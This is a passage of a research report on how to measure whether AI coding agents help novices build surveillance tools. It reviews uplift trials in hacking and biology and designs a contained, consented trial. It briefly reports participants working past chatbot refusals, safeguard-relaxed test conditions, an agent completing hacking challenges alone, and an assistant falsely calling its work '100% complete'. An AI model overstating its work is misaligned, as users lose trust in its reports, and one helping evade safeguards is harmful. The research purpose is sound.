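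The task with the lowest compliance has by far the highest uplift. For the first task, a cheap face search subscription already works for most people. For the camera network, even if the advice is excellent, a novice would still need cameras and the money and permission to install them.

Hussain's results may follow a similar pattern. ChatGPT helped with 12 of the 15 infrastructure requests, the second-highest rate in the study, but a novice could do very little with a paragraph about a large camera system. It helped with a smaller share of the code requests, whose answers a novice is more likely to be able to use. Some of that code, such as a program that matches faces in a folder, resembles what free tutorials already teach.

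Hussain agrees that much of the information is probably available elsewhere, but argues that ChatGPT helps by bringing scattered material together, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions, and that people with little skill could gain more from this than experts. This is plausible, especially for repairing a program that won't run. But each test request was a single question, so the study didn't measure how much follow-up answers help. Hussain leaves a comparison with web search to future work.

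Single questions also say little about whole projects. Suppose a tool takes 20 requests and the assistant accepts each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If one refusal ends the project, only 36% of novices get through. If they can try each refused request once more, 95% do. The compliance rate per request is 95% in both cases. (Participants in uplift trials can run into refusals too, so their results depend on what they are allowed to do next.)

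A coding agent that complies with a request is more likely than an older chatbot to leave the user with a working program, because it also installs, runs and repairs the code. The same compliance rate could therefore lead to more working surveillance tools when the assistant is an agent.

Compliance can at least set an upper limit on uplift. Under the formula, an assistant that helps only 5% of novices can't raise the success rate of novices overall by more than five percentage points, however good its help is. This limit holds only if $q$ counts everyone who eventually gets help, including those who ask again or ask for ordinary-looking parts one at a time. A low compliance rate on a list of openly abusive requests therefore doesn't establish a low limit on uplift.

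## Learning from trials with novices in biology, cyber and programming

Measuring how much an assistant helps novices build surveillance tools would take a randomised trial, and apparently nobody has published one. A December 2026 search of the web and recent preprints found no trial in which some novices tried to build face search, opinion scoring or location profiling with AI and others without it. A company or government may have run one privately. The nearest substitutes are studies of novices who hacked practice computers, worked in a biology laboratory or made ordinary software.

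### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps less-skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants tried "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Half of them could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

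The trial included three attack chains that participants had to complete from beginning to end. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the uplift estimates for completing the chains were not statistically significant, so the larger gain for novices could be due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

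When nearly everyone fails, an assistant that gets people nowhere and one that gets them to the last step will have similar completion rates. The scores on individual questions were more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A novice who wants to build a face search tool has a similar difficulty at the start, when they have nothing installed and can't understand the first error message.

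Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were also 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either.

Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the chatbots and their safeguards together. Novices would probably meet fewer refusals when building a surveillance tool, because much of the work looks like ordinary programming.

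RAND then tried the same challenges with a coding agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real cyber knowledge, and stepped in only when processes hung.

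These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. The trial compared people who had a 2025 chatbot with people who had none, and those with a chatbot still had to carry out its advice themselves. In the rerun, the agent did nearly all the work. The rerun had no novices and no control group, so it shows what the agent can do but not how much it would help a person.

Together, though, the two studies allow a rough guess about uplift. Almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI, and the agent completed all of them. Uplift on those chains should therefore be close to the share of novices who could install the agent, give it a usable instruction and let it finish. RAND didn't measure that share, but if it were 70%, uplift would be nearly 70 percentage points. Sperisen and colleagues think installing Claude Code may still put off some non-technical users,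 although a chatbot can talk them through it.

The rerun probably makes the agent look slightly better than it is. One model used progress that another model had already made on the target system, which saved it time and money. The challenges also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

A surveillance trial could become outdated just as quickly. RAND published its trial in late May 2026 and the rerun less than a month later. By then, the finding that novices mostly fail at the harder chains applied only to an older kind of tool. Running the newest agent by itself on a trial's tasks costs very little and would show whether the trial's results are still likely to hold.

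### Biology in the laboratory and on a screen

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial of novices in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological sciences. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group used the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

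The main outcome was completing three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, so they recruited too few people for the lower rates they observed.

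As in the RAND trial, AI seems to have helped more with progress than with finishing. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. On one task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The researchers afterwards fitted a model to the pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

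Participants sent the AI 23 messages a day on average, but the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. The models also made mistakes that were hard for novices to catch. On another task, people with AI ordered materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to order the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

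The gains were much larger when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were about as old as those in the laboratory trial. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio.

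This study is weaker evidence about novices than its headline suggests. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Another 47 people did the coding tasks, usually one each. They were new to biology but already knew Python, so their results aren't evidence about people who can't program.

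Part of the difference between the two biology studies probably arises because a novice on a computer can copy a correct answer into the answer box, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry it out by hand, over several days, without spoiling the work. The studies also measured different outcomes, since one scored separate questions and the other required three successes from the same person.

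Even on computer-based tasks, the novices didn't make full use of the models' help. On one set of questions, the models alone scored 0.492, while novices using them scored 0.253. Novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A surveillance trial therefore shouldn't rely on participants to report whether their tools work.

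The one test where AI made no clear difference may be the most relevant to surveillance. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for that test, and people without AI scored 0.582, compared with 0.534 for those with it. The researchers suspect that participants who already had the paper didn't need AI to search for information. The result is shaky, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. A trial that gives everyone a good face recognition tutorial may likewise show less uplift than one where participants have to find it themselves.

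### What non-programmers can finish

Programming studies are closer to the problem, though few of them are randomised trials with true beginners. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how one author, a Romanian primary school teacher with no software background, made an app for managing school trips. She wrote most of a long description of the app she wanted, and her co-author, a database expert, added four technical requirements. Google's tool produced the app in about seven minutes.

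The two of them spent more than 24 hours testing it. Among other faults, a screen meant to show which students had missed the payment deadline for a trip listed every student who had signed up. The same kind of fault in a surveillance tool would put innocent people on a list of suspects.

Other novices don't get as far as a running app. In *From Prompt to Product* (2025), a test of systems that generate apps from a description, the app had failed to deploy in roughly a quarter of 288 checks. Practitioners' accounts are more positive. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed blog posts and similar material and sorted the 132 experiences they described into themes. Quick success accounted for 64% and breakdown or abandonment for 11%, but people are more likely to write about an app that worked.

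Usage data cover far more people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. For each session, a model rated how well the user understood the task, judged whether the user had succeeded, and looked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Sessions rated "novice" ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. At least partial success was much more common, at 77% and 91–92% respectively. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

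A novice in these data is someone new to the task, who may be an experienced programmer. Occupation is a better guide to programming background, and it made little difference to success. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than being able to code. If so, a private investigator who understands the risk of false matches but has never programmed might build a better face search tool than a programmer who hasn't considered that risk.

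There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. People chose their own tasks, so those without a coding background may have picked easier ones, although the gap between novices and others remained when the researchers compared similar tasks. Expertise and success were both rated from the same transcript, so a user who communicates clearly could score well on both. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), a more controlled study, also found that computing knowledge still helps. It had 100 students build apps by prompting alone. Those with better computer science results built better apps, even after the researchers accounted for general cognitive ability. Better writers also built better apps.

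Beginners differ most from professionals in how they check code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who program by prompting, a third of whom had no programming training. All groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, but only the non-developers included people who never check it before use, while about 45% of the professionals always check it. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), all 13 experienced developers observed using agents kept some control over how the agent wrote the code.

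An assistant's assurance that a program is complete is a poor substitute for checking it. When Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* tried to build a messaging server, the assistant called its work a "100% complete implementation". A novice can assess such a claim only by using the program.

Software also has to keep working when people change it. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested three systems, one of them running Claude Opus 4.7, by having them generate four small web apps and then add to, reorganise and modify them. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a controlled study, found that coding agents made people more accurate on a first task, but that those people understood their code less well and were no more accurate when they had to extend it.

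People may not learn the skill from the assistant either. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave ChatGPT to a random subset of 573 consultants for data science tasks beyond their abilities. It raised their scores, though not to the level of experts, and they were no better at answering technical questions afterwards without it. The trial used an older ChatGPT, so the size of the gain is out of date, but people may still depend on the assistant in the same way.

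The largest trial with non-programmers has no published results yet. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment in August with employees of an IT company in India. They randomised 6,806 people, including 2,556 from jobs such as sales and marketing who typically can't code. Each task is to add a feature to a private application, and hidden tests score the result.

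The researchers thought it would be unfair and demotivating to make the non-coders work without AI, so they gave half of them a weaker set of models and half a stronger one, and assumed they would all score zero without AI. That may be close to the truth for adding features to an unfamiliar application, but it would be a bad assumption for surveillance tools, given the tutorials and subscriptions already available.

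### Investigators who build their own tools

Some people who research others for a living already make tools this way. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, interviewed five people in journalism and open-source intelligence (research using publicly available information). None was a software engineer, and two said they had no technical background. One interviewee, the Haaretz reporter Omer Benjakob, has built more than a dozen tools that stay on his laptop.

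These tools are lawful. The interviews aren't a fair sample, because they come from a guide that encourages readers to try the method, but they do show that people with no programming job can build research tools they find useful. A few years ago, that would have meant hiring someone. All five already knew their field, however, so they fit Anthropic's description of experts better than that of novices.

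Eitan Livne needed both software and a large collection of examples to make a program that could identify regional dialects of Arabic. The app builder Base44 gave him a working prototype within days, but he had spent 20 years collecting the examples of each dialect that he loaded into it. Another beginner using Base44 without such a collection would have had working software but little data to put into it.

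### Which domain surveillance software resembles

Building surveillance software is most like ordinary programming, but one feature makes it harder than a hacking challenge and another makes it resemble laboratory work. The table compares the four kinds of task, and its entries are judgements.

| | Laboratory biology | Hacking challenge | Ordinary app | Surveillance tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with one's hands | Essential | None | None | None, except to install cameras |
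| Free components that do much of the work | Few | Some | Many | Many |
| Sign of success | Slow, needs measurement | Immediate and unmistakable | Quick, but faults can stay hidden | Quick for running, slow for accuracy |
| What the builder must obtain | Materials and equipment | A vulnerable target | Often only the user's own data | Other people's data |
| Has to keep working | Only until the experiment ends | Only until the attack succeeds | Usually | For monitoring, but not for a single search |

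The main reason not to apply the Active Site result directly is that building a surveillance tool involves no physical work. An agent can build a face matcher from free components, run it on a folder of photographs and repair it, all without the novice doing anything by hand. If researchers gave novices a current agent and a suitable set of photographs, most would probably have a running program within a day. Some of the control group would also succeed, so the uplift would be smaller than the agent group's success rate.

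The RAND rerun's results may not carry over to face search tools. An agent can confirm that it has solved a hacking challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. A face search tool has no such signal, so the agent can't measure how often the tool gives the wrong name unless someone supplies correctly labelled photographs.

Getting access to data is the part of building a surveillance tool that resembles laboratory work, and none of these trials tested an equivalent step. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether participants could have set up a laboratory themselves. RAND supplied vulnerable systems. Similarly, a surveillance trial that gave participants the data wouldn't show whether they could have obtained it themselves.

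Having to keep a tool running probably reduces the gain further. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autonomous agents increased coding activity by 180%, but final output rose by much less. These developers weren't novices, and releasing software isn't the same as running it. Still, a tool that follows people across several cameras has to cope with lost connections and changed settings for months. That is more like the later changes that broke apps in *FlowCheck* than like the first seven minutes of the school trips app.

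There is very little evidence about novices at this stage. The biology and hacking studies counted a task as finished once participants met its criteria, and Anthropic couldn't see whether people went on using the code they had made.

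## Designing the trial: people, comparison groups, tasks and safe data

Most of the general advice on running an uplift trial comes from two recent works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, contains 33 guidelines based largely on practice in medicine, psychology and economics. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Neither work covers surveillance. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before coding agents could complete the harder tasks in such trials by themselves.

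### Finding and testing novices

"No professional programming experience" is too loose a rule for a trial, because it would admit a physics student who writes Python every week. Fawzy and colleagues separated people who can't code from novices who are learning to, and a trial should at least record which group each participant belongs to. A stricter rule might admit only people who have never earned money from programming, have taken at most one introductory course and fail a short test. In the test, they could try to predict what a five-line program prints and fix another that uses the wrong file name.

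The test matters because background alone is a rough guide to skill. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* compared a skills test with a professional hacking certificate as ways of choosing people for a hacking experiment. Test scores had only a moderate correlation with progress in the experiment (0.344, where 1 would be perfect), but they explained a further 5.2% of the variation in progress after accounting for the certificate. Candidates for that study had every reason to do their best because it needed skilled people, whereas someone who wants a paid place as a novice has a reason to fail. Researchers can reduce this temptation by paying everyone who takes the test, keeping the cut-off secret and asking about jobs and courses beforehand.

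Students are the easiest people to recruit, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most uplift studies will rely on them, although they are likely to be unusually motivated and familiar with AI. Advertising more widely may not bring in many other participants. Hong and colleagues also advertised on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events, but 81% of their participants were undergraduates. Few people with jobs could have attended the study's eight weeks of daily sessions.

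A surveillance trial could be much shorter. *"Can you feel the vibes?"* (2025) describes a nine-hour event at a Brazilian university where 31 undergraduates, some from outside computing, formed nine teams and built working demonstrations by prompting. A novice working alone may need longer than a team, but two weekend days would probably be enough for a first version of a tool. Researchers could then cap the share of students and recruit from small firms, personnel departments and private security, since some real builders might come from these groups.

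Researchers can't recruit stalkers or secret police for the trial. Paskov and colleagues point out that studies of malicious use have to rely on stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real offenders. A volunteer who gets stuck may give up after a few hours, while an obsessed former partner might keep trying for weeks. The trial could therefore underestimate how many determined people would succeed, with or without AI.

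Experience with AI also affects the result. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers should record how often each person uses AI, which tools they have used and whether they have tried an agent. They should also measure writing skill, because Thorgeirsson and colleagues found that it predicted success at building apps by prompting.

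*Principles and Guidelines* recommends using such measurements in the random assignment when a trial has fewer than 500 people. Researchers first sort participants into sets, for example frequent and occasional AI users. They then randomly assign people from each set in small batches, splitting each batch equally among the trial's groups. This prevents one group from getting most of the frequent users by chance. An outsider should make the assignments, as an independent statistician did for Hong and colleagues.

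*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) put people who rarely or never used AI for programming into the groups without AI. This is convenient but should be avoided, because any difference between the groups could come from the people and not from the AI.

Everyone should then receive the same training, before they learn which group they are in. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training on using AI, with examples unrelated to the study's tasks. A surveillance trial should also teach people how to find and install free software, since training on AI alone would help only the groups with access to AI.

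Training participants changes what the trial measures. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use it after a few more years. Results from untrained participants are evidence of how well people use AI now. If a company is deciding whether to release a model that will be available for years, trained participants are probably the better choice.

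### Choosing the comparison groups

A full trial would have five groups of people, plus a set of runs in which the agent works almost alone.

| Condition | What the participants can use |
|---|---|
| Web | Search, tutorials and free software, with AI blocked |
| Chatbot | The same, plus a chatbot that can't run anything |
| Agent | The same as the web group, plus a coding agent with its normal safeguards |
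| Relaxed agent | The same version of the agent, with safeguards relaxed under controlled access |
| Agent alone | No participants: a researcher gives the agent the task and steps in only if it hangs |
| Buying | The same as the web group, plus a budget for existing products |

Each pair of conditions answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Agent and web | How much does a coding agent add to free resources? |
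| Chatbot and web | How much does advice alone add? |
| Agent and chatbot | How much difference does it make when the assistant does the work? |
| Relaxed agent and agent | How much do the normal safeguards prevent? |
| Agent alone and relaxed agent | Does a novice improve on what the agent does unaided? |
| Buying and web | How much of the difficulty can money remove? |
| Agent and buying | Is building with an agent more successful than buying? |

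The agent-alone runs need the same safeguards as the group they are compared with. If their safeguards were stricter, the agent's refusals could make novices in the other group appear to contribute more than they did.

**The web group** is hard to define because search engines now have AI built in. Allowing AI-written search summaries would be more realistic, but the trial would then compare more AI with less AI. Blocking AI gives a clearer result, provided that the researchers describe it as uplift over a world without AI. The web group must also be allowed to install software, as the agent is, or that difference alone will make the agent seem more useful.

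Hong and colleagues let their control group read online forums but not post questions. A surveillance trial should do the same, because a helpful stranger might otherwise write the whole program. However, this rule excludes a kind of help that real novices have.

**The agent group** should use ordinary accounts. If the AI company knows which accounts belong to the study, it may exempt them from its usual checks, so the trial would no longer test the normal safeguards. If it doesn't know, it may ban them halfway through. Researchers could agree with the company beforehand that its checks will run as usual but that a ban won't affect participants outside the study. They would then count refusals and bans during the trial as part of the result.

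**The relaxed group** requires more cooperation from the company. Even with the safety classifiers switched off, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a model may refuse requests because of its training. An open-weight model would be easier to obtain, but any difference from the agent group could then be due to the model's ability. Participants should have access only on site, on logged machines, through accounts that expire when the session ends.

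A group using an agent with relaxed safeguards may not be worth including. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Refusals are probably even rarer for surveillance tools, and a few pilot sessions would show how often the normal agent refuses. If it almost never refuses, relaxing the safeguards can't change much.

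The agent-alone runs cost little, and *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for them. In that study, 13 computing students made simple browser games with an agent. Their games were compared with games the agent made alone, either from a single instruction or with seven more taken from its own suggestions for improvement, to match the number that people typically gave. Games made with a student's help were more enjoyable, creative and stylish, but most games met the brief either way. A surveillance tool only has to meet the brief, so a novice may contribute much less to it than the students did to their games.

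**The buying group** could receive $100 and a catalogue of real products at real prices. The catalogue should exclude stalking apps and face search services that keep uploaded pictures. Participants could run the remaining products on the trial's own data if the sellers' terms allow it.

A person outside the trial can try both buying and building. If a share $p$ of people succeed by buying and a share $a$ succeed with the agent, then the agent's contribution in a world that already has the products lies between two limits:

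$$\max(0,\; a - p) \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min(a,\; 1 - p)$$

The lower limit applies if the same people succeed by both routes, and the upper limit applies if as few people as possible succeed by both. Both limits assume that people have time to try both routes and that having one option doesn't make them worse at the other. Suppose 20% succeed with the web alone, 60% by buying and 80% with the agent. The agent then adds 60 percentage points to the web alone, but only 20 to 40 points once people can also buy.

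On a small budget, researchers should keep the web and agent groups and the agent-alone runs. With 120 participants, two groups would have 60 people each, while five would have only 24 each. Researchers should next add the relaxed group if pilot sessions show frequent refusals, and the buying group if good products exist for the task. The chatbot group is the easiest to drop, since agents are replacing chatbots for this kind of work.

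### Three surveillance tasks and a harmless one

The trial needs data that resemble the real thing, have known correct answers and expose nobody who hasn't agreed to take part.

| Task | Data | What the tool must do | Difficult cases to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Photographs and video of consenting volunteers | Name the people on a list who appear in the video, and nobody else | Volunteers who aren't on the list, relatives, glasses, poor light |
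| Opinion scoring | Invented accounts and posts about an invented dispute | Rank the accounts by hostility to a named organisation | Sarcasm, quotations from opponents, changes of mind |
| Location profiling | Simulated movements in an invented town | Find each person's home, workplace and regular visits | Night shifts, shared homes, missing days |
| Harmless comparison | Photographs of book covers | Match each cover to a library catalogue, or mark it as missing | Worn covers, different editions, poor light |

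For the face search task, researchers might photograph 60 volunteers and film them another day in a closed room, so that no passer-by appears. They could put only 40 of the volunteers on the list, to test whether the tool leaves the other 20 unnamed. Volunteers should vary in age and skin tone and should not know the trial's participants. Downloading an existing face dataset would be quicker, but many consist of web pictures of people who never consented. Computer-generated faces avoid the consent problem, although they may be easier or harder for a tool to tell apart than real ones.

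The set has to stay closed, so participants can't send the pictures to a face search website. The trial can therefore test whether novices can recognise known people on camera, but not whether they can use the web to identify a stranger.

The trial could use invented posts about a plan to close a town's only swimming pool. Researchers assign each account an opinion, and human writers write posts that express it. Posts written by a language model might be unusually easy for an assistant built on a similar model to classify, although they would be faster to produce. Two readers who don't know the assigned opinions should check that the posts express them. Putting the posts on an imitation social network inside the study's own computers lets the trial also test how participants collect them, without touching a real platform.

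Real movement records are unsafe even without names, because a few known positions are often enough to pick out one person. Simulated records avoid this risk, and the simulator also provides the correct answers. The simulated routines must not be too regular, though. If every simulated person sleeps at home at night, a program that labels the night-time location as home will always be right in the trial, but it can be wrong about real people who work nights, such as nurses and security guards.

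The task sheet should describe the result and leave the method to the participant. Hong and colleagues gave people only broad objectives and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, so choosing what to use was part of the test. A surveillance trial can include files that nobody needs for the same reason. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had eight experts agree on the tasks. For surveillance tools, the experts should include people who have investigated real cases.

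Researchers also have to decide whether the sheet mentions an abusive purpose. If it does, some participants will copy the wording into the agent and get refusals that a real abuser could avoid by not mentioning the purpose. If it doesn't, the safeguards will have fewer signs of misuse to detect. A neutral description is the better default, and participants should write their requests in their own words. A larger trial could give half of each group a sheet that states the purpose.

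The harmless task shows whether the agent's help is specific to surveillance or simply help with programming. With $A$ for the agent group's success rate, $W$ for the web group's, and subscripts for the surveillance and harmless tasks, the specific part is

$$D = (A_s - W_s) - (A_h - W_h)$$

In a hypothetical result, the agent raises success at face search from 30% to 80% and at matching book covers from 30% to 85%. $D$ is then 50 − 55, or −5 percentage points. The agent helps no more with surveillance than with other programs, and occasional refusals might explain the small shortfall, but it still raises success at building the surveillance tool by 50 points. Removing knowledge of surveillance from the model would then be unlikely to help much, because most of the gain would come from the model's general programming skill.

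This comparison depends on the two tasks being equally hard without AI, which the researchers can check with a small web-only pilot. Matching book covers is a reasonable comparison for matching faces because both tasks use free software to match pictures against a list. It is a poorer comparison for the tasks involving posts or movements, so a trial that uses all three surveillance tasks should add harmless versions of those two, such as sorting product reviews and planning delivery routes.

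Each participant could do one surveillance task and a matching harmless task, in random order. Doing all the tasks would exhaust them, and what they learned from one would help with the next. A second session a week later could test whether the tool they built keeps working when a camera produces a different kind of file or the imitation social network changes its layout.

Even a thorough set of tasks covers only some of the ways to reach a harmful result. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study didn't test. Trial researchers should therefore write down what each possible result would imply about real surveillance before the trial starts.

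### Software for running the sessions

Existing platforms such as VibeJam could save researchers much of the work. VibeJam runs in a browser, so participants don't have to install anything. Researchers can choose the model, and the platform records most of what participants ask, accept and change. It offers an agent that edits files, a chatbot that only answers questions and a mode for drafting plans, all in one interface. The shared interface suits a comparison between the agent and chatbot groups, because *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that conditions look the same except for the AI.

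Balepur and colleagues designed VibeJam for making websites, with only one level of files, so a surveillance trial would have to extend it to handle video and larger data sets. Its standard agent is open source, and a trial of a commercial agent should use that agent's own interface. VibeJam also lets participants download their work and gives them a script for publishing it online, and a surveillance trial would have to remove both features.

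Researchers can use another platform, UXLab, to compare ways of finding information. *From SERPs to Agents* (2026) used it to set up a study of two AI search systems, including consent pages and questionnaires, in less than two hours, and then recruited people online. Remote sessions are cheap, but researchers can't see whether a participant is asking an AI on a phone or copying the finished tool, so a surveillance trial should take place on site.

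### Consent, law and review

Both the participants who build the tools and the volunteers whose faces the tools will recognise have to consent. Volunteers should know that strangers will write software to identify them, how long the researchers will keep the pictures and whether any will leave the building. Pictures may leave by accident, because an agent that opens a photograph usually sends it to the AI company's computers. The researchers need either a contract requiring the company to delete the images or a setup that prevents the agent from viewing them. Volunteers should be able to agree to some uses and refuse others.

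The law may require much of this anyway. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation specially protects data that identify people by their faces. Explicit consent is one of the few grounds for using such data, and people can withdraw it at any time. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private organisations to get a written release before they collect face measurements and to publish a schedule for destroying them. Organisations must destroy the measurements once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the organisation, whichever comes first. If a volunteer withdraws, the researchers may therefore have to delete both the photographs and every list of numbers that participants' tools computed from them.

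An ethics board has to approve the trial before recruitment starts, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months. The board will mainly consider risks to participants and volunteers. Under American federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. This leaves out one of the main risks of a surveillance trial, that its results could help someone build better tools.

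Hong and colleagues faced a similar gap and set up an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders had a representative on it. A board for a surveillance trial might include someone from a domestic abuse charity, a privacy lawyer and a face recognition specialist. If an AI company supplies the relaxed agent, the contract should protect the researchers' right to publish, and the company shouldn't have a vote on whether they do.

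Participants will keep the skills they learn in the trial. Free tutorials already teach most of what someone needs to match faces in a folder, so that task adds little risk. Teaching people to hide a tool or collect data from real platforms would add more, so the tasks should include neither. Researchers can also withhold individual accuracy scores so that participants don't learn which approach worked best. In a debriefing, researchers should explain the laws on stalking and data protection, and tell participants where to get help if they think someone is monitoring them. Some participants will already have had that fear, so researchers should warn them about the subject in the consent form.

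*Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control group access to the AI after the study, for fairness. In this trial, researchers could offer them a lesson on using an agent for a harmless project.

### Containing the tools and reporting the results

Participants should work on the study's computers, with no way to attach a drive or sign in to a personal account. The network should reach only approved websites and the agent's servers, and researchers should collect phones at the door. Fully disconnected computers would be safer, but the web group needs internet access, and most commercial agents don't run offline.

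After scoring, the researchers should destroy the finished tools, the stored face data and any backups. They should also arrange for the AI company to delete the session records that contain code, because anyone with those records could rebuild the program. An independent custodian could hold one encrypted copy until a fixed date so that disputed scores can still be checked, provided the volunteers have consented.

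This conflicts with another of the 33 guidelines, which recommends sharing data, materials and code. Researchers can safely publish most of what a reader needs: how they defined a novice, what each group could use, the exact version of the agent, which safeguards were on, how long people had and how many succeeded. They should withhold the tools, the session transcripts and any step-by-step account of the most successful approaches.

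A study is of little use if its report withholds too much. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for the task. When details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that party. This would also work for a surveillance trial.

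### Failures and their signs

**AI use in the web group** makes uplift look smaller than it is. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimated that 13% of the control group in an online experiment had used AI anyway. That estimate combines 6% for whom there was direct evidence and 7% whose answers suddenly grew longer after they had left the page. If an agent raised success from 20% to 80% and 13% of the web group secretly used one, the web group's success rate would be 27.8% and measured uplift would fall from 60 points to about 52.

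In a programming trial, the equivalent sign of AI use is a large block of finished code that appears at once. The code could also come from a tutorial, so researchers should compare it with the person's browsing record. Preventing AI use is more reliable than looking for signs of it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, and only four of the 76 people in their control group later reported using AI, all of them occasionally. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, researchers attended every session, checked the screen recordings and excluded one person.

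Practitioners also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. A bonus for a working tool gives participants something like a real builder's motivation, but it also gives the web group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks an hourly rate, with no reward for performance. A modest bonus is probably safe with close supervision on site.

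**A model update during the trial** can change the treatment without anyone noticing. A cybersecurity practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began to refuse many more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers should ask the model's provider for a fixed version and turn off automatic updates to the agent's software. They can also give the agent the same few test requests every morning, since a sudden shift in its refusals or results suggests that the treatment has changed.

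If an update happens anyway, it does less damage when all the groups are working at the same time. The comparison is still fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. Running the web group in March and the agent group in June would be much worse. A trial that lasts two weekends is also less likely to see an update than one that lasts eight weeks. Hong and colleagues' trial lasted eight weeks, and they gave their AI group two new models partway through.

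Participants may behave differently if they know too much about the study's aim. People with the agent may try harder because they think the researchers expect them to win. Those without it may give up, or work unusually hard to prove they don't need it. Participants will know if they are using an agent, but they don't have to be told what the other groups have or what result the researchers expect. The consent form can truthfully describe a study of how people build software with different tools, including software that recognises faces. Researchers who want to conceal more than this need the ethics board's approval and must explain the concealment afterwards.

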